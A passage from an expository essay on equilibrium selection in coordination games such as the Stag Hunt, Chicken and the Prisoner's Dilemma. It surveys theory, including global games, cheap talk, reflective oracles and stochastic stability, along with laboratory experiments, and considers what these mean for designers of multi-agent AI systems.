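The global game selects hare because of the particular kind of doubt it assumes. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) describes a variant by Morris and Shin in which the players also see a public estimate. The private estimates are much more accurate, but the public one has more influence on what the players do, because each knows that the other has seen it. If the public estimate favours the risky choice strongly enough, that choice becomes the only rationalizable one, even where the private estimates alone would rule it out.

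They also use a version of Rubinstein's e-mail game. In Stag Hunt terms, a hare is worth either 2.4 or 5.6, with equal probability, and only the first hunter learns which. If it is 2.4, her computer automatically sends a message to the second hunter's computer, which automatically confirms it. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

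If a hare is worth 5.6, the first hunter hunts hare. A second hunter who has received no message thinks this case has probability 2/3, so he hunts hare too. If the first hunter knows that a hare is worth only 2.4 but has had no reply, either her message or his reply was lost, and the first is twice as likely. There is therefore a 2/3 chance that he received nothing and hunts hare, which makes stag worth at most 4/3 to her, so she also hunts hare. The same argument applies after any number of messages. Even after a hundred confirmations, when each hunter knows the true value, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about a hundred levels, both still hunt hare.

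Replacing 5.6 with −0.8 makes the first hunter certain to hunt stag in that case. Each hunter now assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to the other hunting stag, so stag is worth at least 8/3, which is more than 2.4, and is the only rationalizable choice. After many messages, the hunters in the two versions have identical beliefs about the payoffs, about each other's beliefs, and so on for many levels, yet one pair must hunt hare and the other must hunt stag.

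Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this is true in general, as long as every choice would be strictly best under some payoffs the players can conceive of. For any rationalizable choice and any number of levels k, one can make that choice a player's only rationalizable one by altering her beliefs above level k while leaving those up to level k almost unchanged. Their *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* extended the result to repeated games, where beliefs of this kind can select any payoffs the folk theorem allows. In the dial game, such beliefs could select 99 degrees as well as 30.

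A designer who sets her agents' beliefs can therefore, in principle, select the stag equilibrium. She needs to control only finitely many levels of belief, because the reasoning that eliminates hare takes a finite number of steps. But she has to get all of those levels right, and a belief she never checked could select hare instead. In Chicken, beliefs could even make driving straight the only rationalizable choice for both drivers, with each sure that the other will swerve. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, small changes in beliefs have no effect, because defection is already the only rationalizable choice. A superintelligent agent might also investigate why it holds the beliefs its designer set and drop any that are false, so it would be safer to make them true and show publicly that they are.

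How worrying the theorem is depends on which beliefs count as similar. Weinstein and Yildiz call two players similar if their beliefs agree up to a high level at the time they choose. They acknowledge that Kajii and Morris reached a different conclusion by also requiring the actual payoffs to have been very likely from the start. The second version of the e-mail game fails this test because the true value had only a 50% chance. Some models that pass the test lead both players to the risk-dominant choice, but none leads them to the other one. Kajii and Morris's test may be the better measure if agents come from a known process that rarely produces unusual payoffs, and risk dominance is then harder to overcome.

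Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objected that the theorem in effect drops every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which is too demanding a test in many settings. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, dropped the assumption that all players can reason without limit. In a class of such models, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by deviating) survives small changes in beliefs. A little doubt about each other's reasoning therefore protects both the stag and hare equilibria.

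### Promising to hunt stag

The hunters could also talk before they choose. Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this might achieve nothing, even if they agree to play the better equilibrium. His example has these payoffs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both playing B is payoff-dominant. Both playing A is risk-dominant, since B is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 7/8 sure that the other will play it. Suppose one player promises to play B. If she means it, she wants the other player to believe her, because she then gets 9 instead of 0. If she intends to play A, she still wants to be believed, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise either way, so according to Aumann it "conveys no information about what the players will do".

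The argument depends on the payoff of 8. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used so far, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so someone who intends to hunt hare gains nothing by lying. A designer could therefore make promises more informative by ensuring that no agent profits when another trusts it by mistake.

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin replied to Aumann by distinguishing two properties of a message. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believes it, and self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to play B is self-committing but not self-signalling, and a promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is neither. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that Aumann's argument had force but suspected that talk would still help players considerably in reaching the better equilibrium. Farrell had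 earlier pointed out that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player has already chosen her move when she speaks, but that if she speaks before choosing, she can expect the other to believe her, and B is then her best choice.

Charness tested this on students in Barcelona, with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten in one of the games. When one player sent a written message and then chose a move, both played B in 77 of 90 cases, compared with 17% of cases without messages. In a similar game where senders had to choose a move before writing the message, the results were not dramatically different from those without communication, as Farrell's point would suggest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate, but both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 cases. The effect of messages also seems to depend on the procedure. Charness reports that when Clark and colleagues had both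 players send messages in a game like Aumann's, 81% of the messages announced B but only 42% of the moves were B.

These results show that people often believe such promises, but not that rational agents must. Farrell and Rabin explain that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore messages and so speakers have no reason to make them meaningful. They find this absurd for people who share a language, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how players interpret messages. Rabin showed that with such an assumption and enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least the payoff she would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, this guarantees both hunters the stag payoff, because they have the same favourite equilibrium. In Chicken, it guarantees each player only 2, which every equilibrium already guarantees.

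### Renegotiating a punishment

Players who can talk before a game can presumably also talk during it. Once a defection has set off grim trigger in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players could get 3 a round instead of 1 by agreeing to cooperate again. If they expect to make such an agreement, the threat of permanent defection no longer deters them from defecting.

Farrell and Maskin, in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the situations it can lead to is worse for everyone than another. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can pass this test. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. The offender gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, so the punishment deters defection if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. The victim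 gets 5 in the punishment round, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and so has no reason to forgive early.

The test eliminates every bad equilibrium of the dial game. All the prisoners have the same payoff, so any punishment that raises the temperature makes them all worse off, and they would all agree to cancel it. Without punishments, each prisoner sets her dial to 30.

When players' interests differ, however, very bad equilibria can pass. Permanent mutual defection passes because it always leads to the same payoffs. So does an equilibrium in which two players cooperate but each also gives up 1 every round to reduce the other's payoff by 4, which leaves both with −2. Suppose a player who deviates must then cooperate for two rounds without harming the other, while the other defects and harms her. In each of those rounds she gets −4 and the other gets 4. The best deviation gains 3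 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so it isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 0.83. The punisher won't agree to end the punishment early, because he is better off during it than before.

A stricter test also compares an equilibrium with the other equilibria that pass the weak test. It rules out both of these examples, since patient players could get 3 each instead. But in some games no equilibrium passes the stricter test, and in others several pass that divide the gains differently. Both tests also assume that players will move together from a worse situation to a better one whenever they can, and players with that ability would hardly need help choosing a good equilibrium at the start.

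### Agents that can predict each other

So far, each player has had to guess what the others would do, but superintelligent agents might be able to work it out. The obvious method is to simulate each other, but if they all do this, the simulations never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether another program will return 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that other program consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

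This freedom prevents paradoxes. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to return 1 or 0, then return the less likely number. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers at random with equal probabilities, the program returns each number half the time and neither answer is wrong. To choose between two actions, an agent can describe to the oracle a coin that is more likely to come up 1 than 0 exactly when the first action has the higher expected payoff, and ask whether the probability of 1 is greater than 1/2.

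Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who choose in this way play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. In the Stag Hunt, one oracle answers that stag is better for each hunter, and the answer is correct because both then hunt stag. An oracle that answers hare is correct for the same reason. A third oracle leads them to the mixed equilibrium, where the two actions are equally good and the oracle may answer at random. The agents predict each other perfectly in all three cases, but which equilibrium they play depends on the oracle.

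*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to study agents who start out uncertain about each other and learn from what happens. Such an agent can learn to predict the others if its initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies they use. This condition is the "grain of truth" in the title. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set, but reflective oracles make this possible for a set that includes every computable strategy. The agents then converge to something close to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. In the paper's simpler example, two players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma each consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then defect. They end up either cooperating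 forever or defecting forever, depending on how soon each initially expects the other to defect.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, corrected and extended these results. They say the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about each other, and they find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. More speculatively, they suggest that this assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A designer who built all the agents might supply something similar, but she would then be selecting the equilibrium herself.

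### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter argued in his 1983 *Scientific American* columns that perfectly rational players in identical positions should expect to reach the same conclusion, whatever it is. They should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. He called this "superrationality". It selects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma (a payoff of 3 instead of 1), the stag in the Stag Hunt (4 instead of 3) and 30 degrees in the dial game.

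In the Stag Hunt and the dial game, the recommended outcome is an equilibrium, so a player who accepts the argument has no reason to abandon it afterwards. A hunter also doesn't need to be certain that the other thinks as she does. If she gives probability s to his reaching the same conclusion and otherwise considers his two choices equally likely, stag is worth 2 + 2s to her, which is at least 3 if s is at least 1/2.

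In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument works only for players who treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's choice. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe consider only what their actions cause, so they defect even against exact copies of themselves. Agents with different designs would also have less reason to expect to reach the same conclusion.

In Chicken with the payoffs used so far, superrational drivers both swerve and get 6 each. This is not an equilibrium, so it lasts only as long as each believes that the other will mirror her choice. If both swerving paid only 3 each and the other payoffs stayed the same, the drivers would do best to have one swerve and the other go straight, for an average of 4.5. But superrational drivers can't work out who should swerve, because identical reasoning from identical positions leads both to the same answer. The best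 they can do by reasoning alone is to use the same random strategy. If each swerves with probability q, the average payoff is 9q − 6q², which is highest at q = 3/4, where it is about 3.4, and they still crash one time in sixteen. To do better, they need something outside their reasoning that treats them differently, such as a coin toss that both can see.

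## How learning and evolution settle on an equilibrium

Agents may learn to play an equilibrium even if they cannot reach one by reasoning. If each agent responds to what the others did last time, no agent has to work out what the others expect, and the outcome depends on their initial actions.

### Where the population starts

Suppose a large population plays the Stag Hunt in every period. Each agent chooses stag or hare, plays that choice against everyone else, and then switches to the best response to the choices she has just seen. An agent who hunts stag gets a payoff of 4 times the share of the others who hunt stag, and an agent who hunts hare always gets 3. If more than 3/4 of the population starts with stag, everyone hunts stag from the next period on, and if less than 3/4 does, everyone hunts hare. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning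 process ends at that equilibrium, so hare's basin is three times as large as stag's.

In Chicken, a history of past play can lead to an equilibrium where one driver swerves and the other goes straight, which identical reasoning could not do. Suppose the drivers belong to two groups, and each driver only meets drivers from the other group. If a few drivers in each group revise their choice at a time, the group that starts with the larger share of swervers ends up always swerving, and the other group always drives straight on. The drivers who go straight then get 7 and those who swerve get 2, a gap that may result from a tiny difference at the start.

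A single population of drivers has no such difference. If they revise their choices a few at a time, about 2/3 of them end up swerving, as in the mixed equilibrium. If they all revise at once, they alternate forever between all swerving and all driving straight and crashing, because each choice is the best response to the other. Their payoff then averages 3, less than the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium.

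### Rare mistakes and the long run

A population of best-responding agents that reaches either equilibrium of the Stag Hunt stays there. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, asked what happens if agents occasionally make mistakes. Peyton Young (1993) studied a similar process in *The Evolution of Conventions*.

Suppose ten agents each play against the other nine. Stag is an agent's best response if at least seven of the other nine hunted stag in the last period, because its payoff is then at least 4 × 7/9, or about 3.1, compared with about 2.7 if only six did. In every period, each agent has a small chance of choosing the other action instead of her best response.

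If all ten hunt stag and two of them slip and hunt hare, everyone still sees at least seven others hunting stag, and the population recovers. If three slip, the seven remaining stag hunters each see only six others and switch to hare. The three who slipped see seven stag hunters and switch back to stag, but now only those three hunt stag, so a period later everyone hunts hare. Leaving stag therefore takes three simultaneous mistakes, and by the same reasoning, leaving hare takes eight.

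If each agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each period, three or more agents make mistakes in the same period about once in 8,800 periods, and eight or more do so about once in 230 trillion. In the long run, the population therefore spends about 26 billion periods in the hare equilibrium for each period in the stag equilibrium.

| Chance of a mistake | Average stay at stag | Average stay at hare |
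|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 periods | 2.7 million periods |
| 1% | 8,800 periods | 230 trillion periods |
| 0.1% | 8.4 million periods | 2 × 10²² periods |

As mistakes become rarer, the population stays longer at both equilibria, but its stays at hare grow much faster, so the share of time at stag goes to zero. Game theorists call an equilibrium stochastically stable if its share of time does not go to zero, so only hare is stochastically stable in the Stag Hunt. In general, when two agents at a time play a symmetric game with two equilibria like these, a large population of this kind selects the risk-dominant one because it has the larger basin. Slight doubt about the payoffs leads to the same choice in a global game, but the agents here do not reason about each other.

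### Other ways of learning

Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they learn. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* examines a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which each agent meets one random partner per period, and everyone then copies whichever action earned more on average. Suppose everyone hunts hare until two agents hunt stag by mistake. If those two happen to meet each other, they earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, so everyone switches to stag. Two mistakes can therefore move a population of any size from hare to stag.

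In a population of 100, it takes at least 21 mistakes to leave stag, because stag hunters still earn at least 3 on average when there are fewer. Stag is then the stochastically stable equilibrium. In a population of four, one mistake can be enough to leave stag, and hare is stochastically stable instead. These conclusions hold when mistakes are rare enough for the size of the population. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes how adding players can move such a population from the efficient equilibrium to the risk-dominant one. In a large population, chance differences in who meets whom average out, so a few stag hunters no longer look successful.

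Attitudes to risk also affect which equilibrium is selected. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), a parameter for these attitudes sets the boundary between the two basins. Suppose an agent values a gamble at (1/θ) ln E[e^(θ × payoff)], where E is the average over the possible outcomes and θ is positive if she likes risk and negative if she dislikes it. With θ = 1, she prefers to hunt stag once 36% of the others do, so stag has the larger basin and the population settles on it in the long run. With θ = −1, she prefers stag only once 97% of the others hunt it. A designer might instil such an attitude, but this would in effect change the game, since payoffs are supposed to measure everything an agent cares about. Reinforcement learners and populations of language models follow other rules.

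### Controlling the mistakes

In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) let the chance of a mistake depend on what the population is currently doing. In their example, two agents get 8 each if both choose the first option and 6 each if both choose the second. An agent who chooses the first option alone gets 0, and one who chooses the second alone gets 4. If mistakes are equally likely whatever the population is doing, it spends nearly all its time at the worse equilibrium.

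But agents who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. Bergin and Lipman therefore set the chance of a mistake at ε in the basin of the worse equilibrium and at ε^α in the basin of the better one. In their example, a large population settles on the better equilibrium if α is above 3/2. In the Stag Hunt, α has to be above 3, because moving the population from hare to stag takes about three times as many mistakes as moving it from stag to hare.

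Suppose the ten agents err 10% of the time near hare and 0.1% of the time near stag. They now spend about three quarters of their time at stag. If a designer then cuts both error rates by a factor of ten, the agents again favor hare, spending about 27,000 times as long there as at stag. Keeping the two rates in a fixed proportion is therefore not enough to keep the agents mostly at stag. As mistakes near hare become rarer, mistakes near stag have to become rarer much faster.

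Bergin and Lipman proved a general version of this. For any long-run pattern that a process could show without mistakes, including any division of time between its equilibria, some choice of small mistake rates produces a pattern arbitrarily close to it. Rare mistakes therefore select an equilibrium only if we assume something about how their rates vary, and different plausible assumptions favour different equilibria. Stag is favoured if satisfied agents experiment less, but hare is favoured if agents take more care to avoid larger losses, because an agent loses 3 by straying from hare and only 1 by straying from stag.

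A designer may be able to set the rates herself, so she does not need to settle which assumption is natural. She could build agents that experiment freely when their payoffs are poor and hardly at all when they are good. This would help in the Stag Hunt, where everyone does badly at the same time in the worse equilibrium. It would not select an equilibrium in Chicken, because the drivers who swerve would keep experimenting in either pure equilibrium. Payments could also steer learners, but they would change the game.

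Norman shows in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that varying mistake rates change both how long a population takes to move between equilibria and which one is selected in the long run, but that small steps are still the best way to move. If ten agents each err 1% of the time, three successive moves requiring three mistakes each take about 26,000 periods in total, while a single move requiring nine mistakes takes about 10¹⁷ periods.

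### Suspecting the other player of a short memory

A player can also learn what kind of partner she has during one long game. Aumann and Sorin's result relies on such learning. In their model, two players share a best outcome, and each slightly suspects that the other is an automaton with a short memory. The players themselves remember everything, and neither rules out any automaton that makes the same move in every round.

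Suppose two players of a long repeated Stag Hunt always hunt hare. One of them could start hunting stag in every round, as a very simple automaton might. The other would notice that this was not part of the equilibrium and conclude that she faced an automaton. Because the game is long, she would benefit from trying various sequences of moves to find out which automaton it was. She would conclude that her partner always hunts stag, and her best response would be to hunt stag too. The player who pretended to be an automaton would gain, so always hunting hare cannot be an equilibrium.

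The short memory makes this investigation safe and limits how long it takes. If the automaton reacts only to the last ℓ moves and each player has two possible moves, ℓ × 2^ℓ + 1 rounds are enough to identify its behaviour. That is 161 rounds if it remembers five moves and about 21 million if it remembers twenty, although a cleverer order of moves would shorten the search. A longer memory therefore requires a longer game or more patient players.

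The result fails with unlimited memory. In one of Aumann and Sorin's examples, the players are stuck at an outcome that gives each of them 2, although 3 each is possible. One of them could start making the move that leads to 3. But the other suspects that this move comes from an automaton that will punish her forever if she ever responds in kind. If she thinks this likely enough, she does not respond, and both stay at 2. Automata that recall only a few rounds can also punish forever if they can use their own past moves to record that a punishment is under way. With three players, any two can use each other's moves to keep such a record against the third.

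The result also covers only pure strategies. Aumann and Sorin give a game in which both players get 1 if both choose the first option and 0 otherwise. With mixed strategies, even this simple game can have equilibria with any average payoff from 0 to 1.

Conflicting interests are a more serious obstacle. Suppose one equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 2 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 2. Each player would like to pose as an automaton that insists on her preferred equilibrium. Aumann and Sorin outline a proof that this game has no pure equilibrium if it is long and the suspicions are small. They conjectured, "with some trepidation", that the same is true whenever no outcome gives both players their highest payoff, which would include Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

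In some special cases, similar limits do favour cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Aumann and Sorin recount a calculation from 1978 in which each player could react only to the other's last move, which left each with eight strategies. Repeatedly deleting strategies that were never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse left only tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) obtained cooperation in a long but finite game by assuming a small probability that one player follows tit-for-tat. Aumann and Sorin objected that tit-for-tat was then "the input to the theorem as well as the output".

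Limits on the players' own memory have much less effect. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* shows that the equilibrium payoffs of players with limited recall still depend on how severely the others can punish them, much as in the folk theorem. Thomadsen and Bhardwaj, in *Cooperation in games with forgetfulness*, found that forgetful firms may be unable to punish a deviator, but that under some conditions forgetfulness makes severe punishments possible.

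### Strategies that a computer can carry out

Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, required only that each strategy be one a computer program can carry out, a far weaker limit than short memory. They studied two players who repeat a game forever without discounting, again with one outcome that is best for both. Each player allows for a small chance that the other follows some unintended program. The probabilities of these programs must be computable and cover a large enough set of programs. As the chance of an unintended program goes to zero, the only equilibrium payoffs that remain are those of the outcome that is best for both.

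*Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) explains how this works and extends it to any finite number of players. Since all computer programs can be listed in order, a player can show that she intends to cooperate by ruling out the uncooperative programs one at a time. In the first round she simulates the first uncooperative program on the list and makes a different move. In the second round she does the same with the second program, and she continues down the list. After enough rounds, the uncooperative programs she has not ruled out are very unlikely compared with the cooperative program she is following. The other player then expects her to cooperate, and the best response is to cooperate too.

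When there are more players, they reveal their intentions one after another, each because doing so will lead the next to follow. With infinitely many players, the result fails because there is no last player. The result also depends on players not discounting future payoffs, since the elimination can take very many rounds and an impatient player might not think it worthwhile. *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (Anderlini, 1995) obtains a similar result for games played only once, after one round of free and unlimited talk.

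Being a computer program is not enough to make an agent cooperative. In *Cooperation and Punishment*, Evans and Thomas (2000) argue that the 1995 result comes from its restrictions on what players may believe about each other, not from computability. They also show that strong results of this type require the players to suspect each other of "draconian" strategies, which punish as severely as possible. This fits the earlier finding that the right kind of doubt can select almost any equilibrium. Every AI system that runs on a computer meets the computability condition, but it may not have suitable suspicions or unlimited patience. The argument also applies only when one outcome is best for everybody, which is not true in Chicken, where both drivers would want to prove that they will never swerve.

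### Why better learners can get stuck

Superintelligent agents would have little reason to suspect each other of forgetting what happened a few rounds ago, so they probably can't reach cooperation the way Aumann and Sorin describe. But an intelligent agent can leave a bad equilibrium on purpose. Suppose two players are stuck at hare, and one of them always makes the best response to the other's last move. The other can switch to stag, losing 3 in the first round. From the next round on, both hunt stag and she gains 1 per round, so switching is worthwhile if her discount factor is at least 0.75. In the group of ten, seven agents would have to switch together, and each would need a reason to expect the other six to join in.

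Agents who cannot organise this can leave an equilibrium only through mistakes, and more capable agents make fewer of them. If the ten agents reduce their mistake rate from 10% to 0.1%, their average stay at stag rises from 14 periods to 8.4 million. Larger populations stay even longer, because more agents must err at once. A hundred agents need 25 simultaneous mistakes to leave stag. If they err 1% of the time and play a billion periods per second, they will stay at stag for about 27 billion years on average, and a population that starts at hare will stay there far longer. Hare still wins in the long run, but not on any timescale that could matter to a designer, so the equilibrium the agents play depends almost entirely on where they start.

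Learning more accurately has a similar effect. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) points out that if agents tend to adopt what works better but don't always do so, a single mistake can be enough to move them out of an equilibrium, because others may happen to copy it. If agents respond immediately and correctly, they undo each mistake before another can add to it. Experience can also make agents more rigid. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Blume in which agents experiment less in a situation the more often they have been in it, so whatever they happened to do early on can become permanent.

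This makes the early stages important for a designer whose agents inherit their habits from humans or from older AI systems. If 70% of the population hunts stag when the agents take over, perfect best-responders will all hunt hare one period later. Slower learners would also drift toward hare, but the designer would have some time to raise the share of stag hunters above 3/4.

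## How human groups differ from idealised agents

People play these games with short memories, frequent mistakes and only a rough idea of what the others intend. Their shared culture also gives them some common expectations before play begins. Laboratory experiments show which equilibria people reach when theory allows several, and how much the outcome depends on group size, experience and the chance of meeting again.

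### When one low choice spoils everyone's

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known case of groups converging on their worst equilibrium. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking. In each round a participant earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in her group, minus 10 cents times her own effort.

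Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. A participant who chooses a higher level than the others pays for the extra effort and gains nothing from it, while one who chooses a lower level saves 10 cents per level but loses 20. Each participant earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1, but a participant who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns $0.10. The game is a stag hunt with seven effort levels, and all the players agree on which equilibrium is best.

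*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that choices in groups of 14 to 16 varied widely at first and then fell quickly, with 72% of participants reaching the lowest effort within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, and 96% of participants chose 7 by the fifth round. When the cost of effort returned, 84% chose the lowest level within five rounds. Having just seen nearly everyone choose 7 did not prevent this decline, perhaps because what people choose when effort is free reveals little about what they will choose when it is costly.

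Some of the same people then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Efforts showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

The difference between pairs and large groups follows from the payoffs. Raising one's effort by one level costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else's effort is at least that high, so it pays only for someone who is at least 50% sure of this. In a pair, that means being 50% sure of one person. In a group of 16, a participant who judges the other 15 independently must be about 95.5% sure of each of them. It is also easier for one person to lead in a fixed pair. If both partners are at level 1 and one moves to level 7, she loses 60 cents in that round and earns an extra 60 cents in every later round if her partner follows. In the large group, the same move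 costs as much and gains nothing unless all 15 others follow.

Payoff dominance selects effort 7 regardless of group size, so it describes these participants badly. Risk dominance describes them better. In a pair, it is neutral between 1 and 7 because deviating alone costs 60 cents in either equilibrium, and the pairs with changing partners did drift.

In related experiments by the same team, payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine. With a few minor exceptions, every group settled completely on the median of its own first round. Crawford explains the contrast by how each equilibrium responds to a small disturbance. When payoffs depend on the minimum, one player's switch to a lower effort makes that effort the better choice for everyone, so the best equilibrium has almost no basin of attraction. One player's switch barely affects the median, so the group stays near where it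 started.

### Learning to cooperate, or not to

In the minimum-effort game, people fail to reach an equilibrium that they all prefer. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma adds a temptation to exploit the other player. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) studied how people learn to play it. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the same pair would play another, so the probability of continuing served as the discount factor δ. The 266 participants, undergraduates at New York University, each played between 23 and 77 of these repeated games, usually with a new partner each time.

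When both players defected, each earned 25 points. When only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. When both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. The table shows the share of participants who cooperated in the first round of a game. The third column shows the minimum probability a participant must assign to her partner playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be her better choice too.

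| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | Confidence needed | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Cooperation nearly disappeared where it could not be an equilibrium. In the other five treatments, cooperation could be an equilibrium and, by most definitions, would survive renegotiation, yet its rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Even in the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, the rate rose between the first game and the last in only six and fell in the other three.

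The confidence column explains much of this. As with the stag hunters who learned from past play, cooperation should spread if its initial rate is above the confidence needed and shrink if it is below. Between the first game and the average over all games, the rate moved in the expected direction in four of the five treatments, all but the one with a payoff of 48 and an even chance of continuing. Luck also mattered. With a payoff of 40 and a 3/4 chance of continuing, a participant whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 34 percentage points more likely to open the same way.

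With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the needed confidence has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the other player follows grim trigger and 1 − p the probability that he always defects. Against grim trigger, cooperating gains (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) in total compared with always defecting. Against a permanent defector it loses 1, in the first round only. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

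p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

At δ = 0.5, where cooperation first becomes an equilibrium, a player must be certain that her partner will cooperate before she does so herself. At 0.6 she needs to be 50% sure, at 0.75 she needs 20%, and at 0.99 about 0.5%. Very patient agents would hardly need trust, since finding out whether the other will cooperate risks only one bad round out of many. This is a reason to expect more cooperation from patient superintelligent agents than from students. But the calculation covers only a choice between two strategies, and does not help with a partner who offers to cooperate on unequal terms.

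*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) supports the same reading with a larger dataset, pooled from 15 papers and covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. By the seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. The figure was 56% when cooperation was also risk-dominant.

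The survey shows why the existence of a cooperative equilibrium predicts so little about whether people cooperate. Suppose the lone cooperator in the game above gets −15 instead of 0. Grim trigger still becomes an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.5, because a player who is certain her partner will cooperate can ignore that payoff. But at δ = 0.75, she must be 80% confident that her partner will cooperate, up from 20%, for cooperation to be worthwhile. Cooperation was very low in one experiment in the survey that used an equivalent game.

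Experience also makes people respond more strongly to the chance of future rounds. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% lifts cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. Idealised agents should resemble the experienced players more than the novices. But experience moved people further toward whichever equilibrium the payoffs and their early partners favoured, which was not always the best one.

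### Focal points

Players who cannot talk may still coordinate if one equilibrium stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* recounts one of Schelling's examples, in which each player silently names a number greater than zero and all of them win a prize if their numbers match. Matching on any number is an equilibrium, and the prize is the same for each, but people tend to choose 1.

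Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied pure coordination games, where players only need to match and every match pays the same. Experiments on such games generally support Schelling. The support is much weaker when players prefer different equilibria, as in Chicken, where even a conspicuous label does not guarantee coordination. In one of the median experiments by van Huyck and colleagues, all seven common effort levels paid the same, which made it close to a pure coordination game, and participants seemed to use the numbers on the options to coordinate.

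Focal points need a shared way of describing the options, as two traffic games from Crawford show. Drivers who meet head-on on a narrow road avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. Drivers who meet at a crossroads do well if one goes and the other stops. Swapping the names of one driver's options turns the first game into the second, so most of game theory treats them as identical. In practice they differ because everyone can follow the rule "keep left" but not the rule "go". Drivers at the crossroads need something that distinguishes them, such as a traffic light that is green for one and red for the other, so that everyone can follow the rule "go on green".

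Idealised agents, as usually described, have no habit of thinking of 1 first. An agent could know that people usually choose 1, but it would have reason to use that fact only if it expected its partner to use it too.

### Harmful norms

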